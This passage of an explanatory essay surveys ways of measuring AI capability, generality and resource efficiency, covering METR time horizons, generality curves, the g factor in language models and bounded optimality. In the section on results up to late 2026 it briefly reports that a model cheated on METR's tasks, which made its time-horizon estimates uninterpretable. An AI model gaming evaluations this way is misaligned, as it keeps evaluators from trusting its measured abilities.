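Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and the psychologist María Victoria Hernández-Lloreda later proposed *universal psychometrics*, a broader programme for measuring the abilities of animals, people, machines and groups of these on common scales. The anytime test was an early step towards it.

Failure rates don't work as a measure of difficulty for machines, because anyone could raise them on almost every question by making a million copies of a weak chatbot. Universal psychometrics therefore derives difficulty from the task itself, as the C-test does, and extends the idea to tasks in which the agent acts. The difficulty of such a task is the search effort needed to find a policy that performs acceptably.

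How hard a task is therefore depends on what counts as acceptable. In the coin game where each coin lands heads nine times in ten, the tiny policy "always guess two" wins 81% of rounds. The task is very easy if an acceptable policy has to win 80% of rounds in the long run, but impossible if it has to win 82%.

How a task is presented also affects its difficulty. Legg and Hutter mention that rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through their other senses, so a rat that fails a visual version of a task might pass one based on scent. They also point out that an animal trained with rewards has to work out what the task is as well as solve it, and a poor score doesn't show which part went wrong. A person who reads the instructions only has to solve the task. The same abstract task, with the same computed difficulty, can therefore take two subjects very different amounts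 of work.

### Rating what a question demands

For most tasks that people care about, such as answering a medical question, nobody can compute anything like Kt. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), on which Hernández-Orallo also worked, instead uses ratings on 18 scales for different demands, including several kinds of reasoning and knowledge. A rubric for each scale describes what a question at each level requires, and a language model applies the rubrics to every question.

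If a system fails a question that requires a lot of knowledge but little reasoning, and passes others that require a lot of reasoning but little knowledge, it probably lacks knowledge. A single difficulty score couldn't show this. A question's level on each scale doesn't depend on how many systems can answer it. The scales also start at zero and have no maximum, so examiners can add harder questions without changing the ratings of the old ones.

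*General Scales* applied the method to 63 tasks and 15 language models. The ratings predicted which individual questions a model would get right. On questions from new tasks and benchmarks, they did better than predictors trained on the text of the questions.

The rubrics describe demands in human terms, but different things may be hard for a machine. Counting the letter *r* in "strawberry" is very easy for an adult, but language models used to get it wrong because they process text in chunks of several letters. Combining the 18 levels into a single measure of difficulty also requires deciding how much each demand counts.

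### Human time as a yardstick

METR, a research non-profit, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. A system with a two-hour horizon would complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

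The tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do them as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one hour and four hours average to two. It then runs each AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate:

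*log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(human time)*

Here α reflects the system's ability, and β reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The log-odds are zero when success and failure are equally likely, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading the horizon as the time an AI can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. A thousand one-hour maths problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. METR's idea of a long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

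*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests that longer tasks are harder for AI because an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute the task would take a human. If so, an agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed at half of two-hour tasks and a quarter of four-hour tasks. It would reach 80% only on tasks of up to 39 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of less than two minutes.

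Task length predicts a system's average success better than its success on individual tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks of similar length can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are for the same system.

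### Results up to late 2026

Kwa and colleagues measured a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and found that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. Weeks later METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast had been much too conservative.

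By then METR was running out of hard tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. Cotra adds that the human times for long tasks were more often guesses than measurements. With so few long tasks, small changes to the analysis also affect the results more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

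Cheating made the next results even harder to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of about 11 hours if METR counted the runs in which the model cheated as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

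### Does human time measure difficulty for AI?

The steady doubling on METR's chart is easy to misread, because each doubling of human time may not add the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) checked this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI using its human time and which systems succeeded at it, without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time.

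Across the whole set, tasks that took people longer were usually harder for AI. But difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A system whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both jumps are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could also hardly rise among tasks longer than a day, where there is little data to check.

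Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each system that doesn't involve human time. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched METR's published horizons (*R*² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how much better AI systems have become at these tasks, even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading. The task difficulties are still specific to the systems tested, most of which are similar language models. A very different kind of AI might find other tasks hard.

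The human times contain errors too. METR's averages leave out failed human attempts, so a task that defeats most people can look shorter than it is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for these failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. That makes sense, because an error that changes every human time by the same factor also changes every horizon by that factor, which leaves the growth rate the same. A bias that affected only the longest tasks could still distort the growth rate.

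Outside software, the time a task takes people can be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work in which human time barely predicted AI success at understanding videos, and only weakly predicted it across a broad range of paid work. AI systems fail at some spatial puzzles that people solve in seconds, and computers can do some calculations almost instantly that would take a person years. Human time measures difficulty for people with a particular education and tools, so it is closer to Solomonoff's jump size, with human knowledge as the prior, than to Kt.

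Both approaches are hard to apply to tasks without a clear right answer. Levin search needs a way to check each candidate, and METR's original tasks had automatic scoring. The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

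The gap also appears in everyday work at AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the difference may come from whose working time sets the length of a task. METR's contractors start each task knowing nothing about the project, while an employee who knows the code might do the same work in a quarter of the time. A two-hour horizon measured against the contractor would then be a 30-minute horizon measured against the employee. That would explain only a factor of four, and much of the rest may come from how messy real work is. METR's research found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they do substantially worse when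 people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

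## Separating breadth from strength

An agent that does very well on tidy tasks and badly on messy ones can have the same average score as an agent that does fairly well on both. Suppose two agents take a test that covers five subjects at five levels of difficulty, with 20 questions per subject at each level.

| Difficulty | All-rounder | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 100% | 60% |
| 1 to 2 | 100% | 60% |
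| 2 to 3 | 80% | 60% |
| 3 to 4 | 20% | 60% |
| 4 to 5 | 0% | 60% |
| **Average** | **60%** | **60%** |

The specialist answers every question in three subjects and none in the other two. The all-rounder answers easy questions in every subject but very few hard ones.

Variation in a system's score from task to task can be a misleading measure of its breadth, because it depends on how questions are grouped into tasks. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two agents each get 15 of 24 questions right. When the questions are grouped into six tasks, the first agent scores something on every task and the second scores nothing on two of them, so the first looks more general. But the second agent gets the easy questions right and fails as they get harder, while the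 first makes mistakes at every level of difficulty and gets every question in one subject wrong. Grouping the same answers by subject would have made the first agent look narrower.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues instead define generality by difficulty, which avoids having to choose the subjects in advance. A fully general agent succeeds at every task up to some level of difficulty. That level can be low, so an assistant that can only do simple things can still be general.

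### Curves of success against difficulty

The measurement starts with a curve of an agent's success rate at each level of difficulty. The area under the curve is the agent's *capability*, or its strength on this set of tasks. Each level in the table is one unit wide, so the all-rounder's area is 1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0 = 3. The specialist's is 5 × 0.6, which is also 3. An agent that solved everything up to difficulty 3 and nothing beyond it would have the same capability.

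Unlike an average, the area doesn't depend on how many questions the examiner includes at each level. If the examiner added 1,000 questions of the easiest kind, the all-rounder's average would rise to 87%, but its capability would still be 3.

Generality depends on where the successes lie:

*M = success rate × difficulty, added up along the whole curve*

*spread = √(2M − capability²)*

*generality = 1 ÷ spread*

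M grows when successes on hard tasks replace successes on easy ones. If an agent solves everything up to difficulty 3 and nothing beyond, M is 4.5, so the spread is zero and generality is infinite. If we take the midpoint of each level in the table as its difficulty, the all-rounder's M is 4.7, which gives a spread of about 0.63 and a generality of about 1.6. The specialist's M is 7.5, which gives a spread of about 2.4 and a generality of about 0.4. The two systems have equal capability, but the all-rounder is nearly four times as general.

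When a curve falls in a smooth S shape, capability is roughly the point where it drops and generality is how steeply it drops. METR's fitted curves have this shape, with the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. A system's time horizon therefore corresponds to its capability, and β, the steepness of the curve, to its generality. A system with a steeper curve is also more predictable, because if it can solve one task, it can probably solve any easier one.

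A flat curve has several possible explanations. The specialist's curve is flat because it ignores two subjects, but a system that made careless mistakes on 40% of all questions would have the same curve. A poor measure of difficulty would also flatten the curve by mixing easy tasks with hard ones. GPT-5 either always solved or always failed most of METR's tasks that take humans around two hours. Carelessness can't explain such consistent results, but narrow ability or a weak link between human time and difficulty for AI could.

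Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also argue that breadth makes good use of limited resources. If all tasks are equally common and equally rewarding, an agent gets more successes for the same effort by covering the easy ones first. An animal that can handle two easy situations will tend to do better than one that can handle only one hard situation.

### Results for people, animals and AI systems

To compare tests with different scales of difficulty, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues adjusted generality to run from −1 to 1. A flat curve scores 0, and a perfect step from success to failure scores 1. An agent that solves only the hardest tasks scores −1.

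In the first test, 496 people each tried 23 mazes, where the goal was to collect as many dots as possible along a route. Their average generality was 0.31, and about 13% scored below zero because they did worse on the easier mazes. On letter series from the C-test, the 48 people were usually more general than the 12 computer programs. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions solved some difficult series but failed simple ones that followed other patterns.

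People also had the highest capability and generality at recognizing distorted pictures, ahead of macaques and six neural networks. On the easiest pictures, only people and macaques consistently scored above 0.6. But in a benchmark that compared people with Q-learning programs, the two groups had similar capability and the programs were more general.

Rats that had already met up to 71 smells had to tell a new smell from a familiar one. Their average generality was only 0.28, and most of their curves were nearly flat. A memory span, the usual summary of such results, therefore describes their memory poorly, because it implies that a rat remembers perfectly up to a limit and then fails.

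Psychologists have long argued over whether general ability is less pronounced in more able groups. Across 13 comparisons, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found little sign that more capable subjects were less general. The clearest exception was a set of 419 programs for classifying iris flowers, where the correlation between capability and generality was −0.32. With another measure of difficulty, it was 0.11, so conclusions about generality can depend on how researchers measure difficulty. The AI systems in these comparisons predate today's language models.

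### The *g* factor

Psychologists usually mean something else by general intelligence. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Factor analysis, a statistical method for summarizing correlations, can usually explain much of this pattern with a single underlying variable, called *g*. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that people's scores on different tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and that *g* typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores.

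A strong *g* factor describes a population, and it doesn't imply that any member of that population is equally good at different tasks. Suppose three AI models score 30%, 60% and 90% on a maths test, and 1%, 2% and 3% on a vision test. The scores correlate perfectly and a single factor explains all the differences, yet every model fails almost all of the vision test. A population of identical all-rounders would have no *g* factor, because their scores wouldn't differ.

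The maze results show a similar contrast between the population and individuals, since no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variation, but some people were very general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also say that adding many copies of one unusual AI system to a population could change the *g* factor completely, but wouldn't affect any system's generality if difficulty came from the tasks themselves.

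### A general factor in language models

Ilić and Gignac studied 591 language models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics. All the scores correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor explained 66% of the variation. These correlations are stronger than is usual in people, partly because the tests for models were often much longer and therefore more reliable. The average correlation was 0.63 among the six shortest tests. The tests were also fairly similar, since none covered spatial ability, short-term memory or speed.

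*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found an even stronger factor, which explained 75% of the variation across 156 models on 10 benchmarks. It also takes this as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found a factor that explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. Newer models tend to be better at everything, which can produce such a factor even if their abilities are otherwise unrelated. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the factor still explained 77% of the variation.

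The factor may be getting weaker. On four of the benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models released since September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a change. Scores close to the maximum could also weaken the correlations, because they leave little variation to explain.

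Krakauer also looked for specialization by subtracting the general factor from the scores. The remaining correlations averaged −0.24, which Krakauer sees as evidence of trade-offs between abilities. But the general factor gave the five benchmarks almost equal weight, so each model's five remainders had to add up to roughly zero, which alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The pattern of pairs is more informative, with competition maths correlating with advanced science, and school maths with programming.

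One objection is that the general factor mostly reflects model size. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general score and its number of parameters, the adjustable values set during training. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) examined 19 reasoning and language tasks and found that the average correlation between them fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after accounting for size. Size therefore explains some of the correlation between tasks, but much of it remains.

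Kearns's further evidence is less convincing. A standard analysis gave one dominant factor accounting for 72% of the shared variation, while Kearns's preferred model, which includes size, gave two large factors accounting for 41% and 36%. But Kearns also replaced a straight-line relationship between ability and score with an S-shaped one. A version with the S shape but without size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%, so including size doesn't seem to have split the factor. Even if size explained the whole factor, larger models might have more general ability.

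Shared training data is harder to rule out. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. A company that adds more and better text may improve its model's history, law and arithmetic together, even if these skills have little to do with each other inside the model. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson similarly suggested in 1916 that people's test scores correlate because different tests draw on overlapping mental processes. Comparing models trained on very different data could test the effect of shared data, but Ilić and Gignac couldn't get information about training data for enough models. They leave open whether their factor represents intelligence or merely achievement, meaning skill acquired through training.

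### Ten human abilities

Researchers can also measure breadth against a fixed list of abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It bases its list of ten abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of factor analyses. The list leaves out physical abilities such as movement and touch. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, so an AI can't make up for a poor memory by being superhuman at maths.

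| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total can still hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an AI with a score of 90 could be unable to store any new memories, and recommend reporting all ten scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights because an AI with no lasting memory could still earn 9 points for speed.

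*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) keeps the ten abilities but replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages that penalize imbalance. For two abilities scored at 90 and 10, the ordinary average is 50, the geometric mean is 30 and the harmonic mean is 18. Fourati's score combines the whole range from the ordinary average to the harmonic mean. On this measure, GPT-4 falls from 27 to 7 and GPT-5 falls from 58 to 24, where 58 is GPT-5's total in the first version of the definition.

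These lower scores partly result from how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. Replacing GPT-5's zero for memory storage with 1% would raise the mean to about 39, although an AI with 1% of a person's ability to store memories would hardly be more useful.

Perception also affects the total score more than the equal weights suggest. GPT-5 earned both of the working-memory points for text but lost most of the other eight on sounds and images. Weak perception also lowered its speed score. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that leading models score 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they get the puzzles as text, so some apparent failures of reasoning are probably failures of vision. Better perception could therefore raise several of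 the ten scores.

A map of human abilities may not suit machines. Ilić and Gignac expected their tests to separate into four abilities from the same theory, but that model didn't fit the data. Apart from the general factor, they found only one group, which combined knowledge with reading.

Another dispute is whether workarounds should count. A model can make up for a lack of lasting memory by rereading a very long record of earlier work, and can look up facts it would otherwise get wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and argue that they create an illusion of breadth. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, any workaround that earned the reward would count in full. The disagreement matters less for long projects, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect rereading to be impractical when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience.

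Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, thinks lasting memory needs a research breakthrough but ordinary engineering can probably close the other gaps. In October 2025 he estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

Newer models are hard to place on this scale. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which came out in November, also relied on the published scores. Gary Marcus, a co-author of the definition, has moved on to other criteria. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in September that AGI had arrived, Marcus disputed it using ten different requirements he had set out in a bet, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely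 Competent*.

### Checkable and open-ended work

The benchmarks used to identify the general factor in language models consist mostly of questions with definite answers, such as a number, a multiple-choice option or a program that passes its tests. A strong correlation among these benchmarks doesn't show that a model that does well on them will also be good at work that depends on judgement.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that models have progressed unevenly on the two kinds of work. In METR's November update, for example, models did much better on checkable tasks than on some that depend on judgement. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd named leading a company as an important skill at which models were still weaker than human experts.

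Forrester, a consultancy, reached a similar judgement about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model wrote its own software tools to solve unfamiliar games, but it retained what it learned only until the session ended. Forrester rated it much lower as a collaborator, because current models don't negotiate trade-offs or adapt to a colleague's preferences over months. This is one firm's assessment against its own criteria, so it is weaker evidence than METR's tests.

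A capability curve would show this unevenness only if the test included enough open-ended tasks. Suppose that, among tasks that take people equally long, a system completes 90% of the checkable ones and 30% of the open-ended ones. Its overall success rate at that length would be 84% on a test with nine checkable tasks for every open-ended one, and 60% on a test with equal numbers of each. Separate curves for the two kinds of task would show the difference regardless of the mix, but examiners would need a reliable way to grade open-ended work.

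## Ratios, budgets and prices: three ways to charge for resources

Measures of capability and breadth usually treat a correct answer that cost a dollar the same as one that cost a thousand. There are three common ways to charge for the difference, and they can disagree completely. Suppose three agents do the same job with these results:

| Agent | Value | Cost | Value ÷ cost | Value − 0.5 × cost |
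|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 1 | 60 | 59.5 |
| B | 80 | 10 | 8 | 75 |
| C | 95 | 100 | 0.95 | 45 |

A wins when value is divided by resources used, and B wins when a price of 0.5 per unit of resources is subtracted from value. With a budget of 100, C wins because all three agents can finish within it and C does the job best. The winner also depends on the size of the budget or price. B wins with a budget of 50, and A wins with a budget of 5. C wins at any price below about 0.17, and A wins at any price between about 2.2 and 60, above which it is better not to do the job.

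The ratio suits someone with many separate jobs and a fixed amount of resources. With 100 units, A can do 100 jobs worth 6,000 in total, while C can do one job worth 95. But the ratio is a poor guide for a single job, because a hundred mediocre diagnoses of one patient don't add up to a good one.

A budget suits a single job with a hard limit, such as an exam. Using less than the limit earns no credit, so if A's value rose to 94, C would still win despite using a hundred times as much as A. If the budget fell from 100 to 99, C would no longer qualify.

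A price makes sense when people can buy more of a resource, or put what is left to other uses, at a steady rate. Otherwise, the option that scores best may need more of the resource than they have. For example, at a price of 0.1, C scores best even if only 10 units exist, which is fewer than it needs.

The ratio also needs a true zero for value. If we subtract 59 from every value, the gaps between the agents stay the same, but the ratios become 1, 2.1 and 0.36, so B ranks first. The same subtraction doesn't change which agent is chosen under a budget or a price. However, a price requires value and cost to have a common unit, while a budget only requires a ranking of the results.

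### Goertzel's ratio

Yudkowsky's division of optimization power is one example of a ratio. Goertzel's efficient pragmatic general intelligence is another, and *The General Theory of General Intelligence* gives its formula:

*efficient intelligence = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ × η(Q) × V ÷ Q*

Here ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, and γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment. V is how well the agent can expect to achieve the goal over a given period, and τ is 1 if that period is sensible for judging the goal and 0 otherwise. Q is the amount of resources used, and η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses that amount. The sum covers all environments, goals, periods and amounts. For simplicity, Goertzel combines memory, time and energy into the single number Q.

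Dividing by Q can reverse a ranking. The household robot scored 0.72 and Deep Blue 0.10 when chores had 90% of the weight. If the robot needed 10 units of resources for each chore and Deep Blue needed one unit for each game, their efficient scores would be 0.072 and 0.10.

An agent can also raise its score under this formula by giving up. The formula multiplies the agent's average success by its average 1/Q, regardless of whether the attempts that used few resources succeeded. Suppose an agent quits immediately half the time, using 1 unit of resources, and succeeds the other half, using 100 units. Its average success is 0.5 and its average 1/Q is 0.505, so it scores about 0.25. An agent that succeeds every time using 100 units scores only 0.01.

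Schaul and colleagues call this ratio "seriously flawed" because it favors agents that act at random but extremely fast, which they call hyperactive. A random agent that earns one point using 0.001 units of resources has a ratio of 1,000, far higher than A's. This is one reason they preferred a time budget. They also suggested letting the environment keep running while an agent thinks, so that being slow does more harm in some environments than in others.

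Goertzel uses the same ratio to measure breadth. He calculates the share of an agent's total efficiency that comes from each combination of goal and environment, then measures how evenly those shares are spread, in bits. An agent that is equally efficient at four equally weighted tasks scores 2 bits. If it succeeds equally well at all four but three of them take 100 times the resources of the fourth, it scores about 0.24 bits. An agent that can do every task therefore looks like a specialist if it needs far fewer resources for one of them.

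Goertzel also mentions treating low use of time, memory and energy as goals alongside the agent's others, which avoids division. One agent then beats another only if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. An agent that scores 70 using 20 units of resources would lose to B, but the method would not rank A, B and C against each other.

### The best program for a given machine

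Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), apply a budget to the design of a whole agent. A perfectly rational chess player always makes the best move, but no program can do this on an ordinary computer under tournament rules. Exhaustive search would choose the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on the clock. Russell and Subramanian therefore compare only programs that the machine can run, and count the effects of any delay:

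*best program = the program l, among all those that machine M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E)*

V(l, M, E) is the expected value of the outcome when machine M runs program l in the set of environments E. An agent is *bounded optimal* if it runs the program with the highest V for its M and E. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory holds about 67 million bits, so there are about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs it could run. At least one of them must have the best expected results in tournament chess, even if nobody knows which.

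Russell and Subramanian show how the best program depends on the type of time limit. Suppose three procedures produce answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 in 2, 5 and 7 seconds. If the deadline is exactly 7 seconds away, the slowest procedure is best. If there is no deadline but each second subtracts a fixed amount from the answer's value, the best procedure is the one with the most value left. Bounded optimality can therefore also use a price on time.

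If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first ten seconds, the slowest procedure has a 30% chance of finishing in time and an expected value of 0.21. The five-second procedure has a 50% chance and an expected value of 0.25. Uncertainty about the budget can therefore change which procedure is best.

The best program can also change with the computer, which makes general results difficult to prove. Russell and Subramanian therefore propose a looser standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program that meets this standard would do at least as well as any other program in sufficiently complex environments if it ran on a machine faster by some fixed factor. They also describe a universal program that runs the best procedure for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four seconds and so on. On a machine four times as fast, it does at least as well as a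 program designed for the actual deadline. One factor of two is needed because the earlier attempts use up to half the time, and the other because the deadline may fall just before a longer attempt finishes. In a simulated mail-sorting machine with letters arriving at random, this program sorted more letters more accurately at every arrival rate, given the fourfold speed advantage.

Bounded optimality can give strange results as a measure of intelligence. A thermostat chip with room for only a few simple programs may well be running the best of them, which would make its program bounded optimal. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is probably not the best program its computer could run, so it would rate below the thermostat. The concept is useful for judging a programmer's work on a particular machine, but comparing the thermostat with the chess computer requires looking at what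 each one achieves.

### AIXI with limits

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter describes *AIXItl*, a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It limits programs to a maximum length of *l* bits and a maximum time *t* per round. AIXItl searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps the programs that provably never overestimate their future reward. In each round it runs these programs, stops any that take longer than *t*, and takes the action recommended by the program with the highest estimate. Without the proofs, a bad program could be chosen because it gave an inflated estimate.

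Hutter proved that, judged by these estimates, AIXItl is at least as good as any program within the limits that has such a proof. A program that acts well but can't justify its actions with a high estimate may still do better.

The limits apply to the programs that AIXItl runs, but not to AIXItl itself, which needs about 2*ˡ* × *t* of computing time for each round. If *l* is 100 bits, or about a dozen characters of code, and *t* is one second, running the programs one after another takes about 10³⁰ seconds, or 40 thousand billion billion years, for a single action. Checking the proofs beforehand takes even longer. Hutter would ideally have liked an agent that stayed within *t* and was at least as intelligent as every other program that did so, but he thought there might not be one. A bounded-optimal program has to run on the same machine as its rivals, so it is subject to the same limits.

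Katayama (2018), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, objects that a limit on program length could be a handicap in a universe of unknown size. Katayama removes AIXItl's limits on both program length and running time by using programming languages in which every program always stops. The resulting agents can calculate the value of any action as precisely as required, but nothing limits how long this takes. *On the Computability of AIXI* showed that even a program with unlimited time has to settle for nearly optimal actions. Hutter had thought that such a program could get closer and closer to AIXI's exact choice.

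### When the environment runs the agent

AIXItl still computes its actions outside the environment it acts in. In 2012 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed *space-time embedded intelligence*, in which the environment computes the agent. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains, the environment can produce a new version of the agent, both program and hardware, at every step. The best agent is the starting program, up to some maximum length, that leads to the highest expected utility over all the versions that follow. According to *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014), the proposal was meant to remove several unrealistic assumptions behind AIXI, including perfect memory, enormous computing resources and an inability to modify itself.

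This approach doesn't need a separate charge for resources. The world changes while the agent thinks, and the agent can use only the memory the environment provides. Legg and Hutter's argument that resource limits are superfluous is much stronger here than in their own framework, where the environment doesn't change until the agent acts.

However, the calculation requires the probability that the environment will produce each possible agent at the next step. Orseau and Ring acknowledged that we know very little about this probability, which depends on how our universe works. The approach also doesn't separate intelligence from the resources an agent starts with, so an agent that starts with a vast computer gets full credit for whatever the computer helps it achieve.

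*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) also treats the environment as a computer that simulates the agent. It uses that environment as the reference machine for measuring program length. This would remove the arbitrary choice of machine in Legg and Hutter's measure, but only for people who knew enough about their environment to calculate with it.

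### A price on deliberation

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, put a price on how much an agent's thinking changes its choices. Before thinking, the agent picks option x with probability p₀(x), and afterwards it picks x with probability p(x). The best new probabilities are those that maximize:

*Σ p(x) × U(x) − (1/β) × Σ p(x) × log(p(x) ÷ p₀(x))*

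The first sum is the expected utility. The second measures how far thinking has moved the agent from its original probabilities, and 1/β sets the penalty for that movement. The solution makes p(x) proportional to p₀(x) × e^(βU(x)), so better options become more likely, especially when β is large and the penalty is small.

Suppose an agent has two options worth 1 and 0, and without thinking it would pick either with equal probability. With β = 1 and natural logarithms, three possible levels of care give these results:

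| Chance of picking the better option | Expected utility | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 73% | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

The best chance is 73%, because the resources needed for greater certainty outweigh its benefit. At β = 5, the best chance rises to 99.3%. The agent keeps its original probabilities at β = 0 and approaches perfect rationality as β grows without limit.

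The logarithm follows from assuming that the cost of narrowing down the options depends only on probabilities, is higher for less likely targets, and is the same whether the narrowing is done in two stages or all at once. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) relates this cost to random search. If each try has a probability p of hitting the target, the search takes 1/p tries on average, and the cost is proportional to the logarithm of that number.

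A search of a million tries therefore has only twice the cost of a search of a thousand, though it might use a thousand times as much electricity. Two programs that end up with the same probabilities also have the same cost, even if one did far more work. Ortega and Braun left the connection with running time and memory for future research. Oddly, narrowing 1,024 equally likely options down to the best one has a cost of 10 bits here, while Yudkowsky would count those 10 bits as the agent's achievement.

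Ortega and Braun also give an example with an ordinary charge for each try. Someone draws balls numbered from 1 to 10 from an urn, putting each one back, and keeps the highest number. High numbers are rare, and each draw costs 0.02. More draws raise the average result by less and less, so it is best to stop after about 35.

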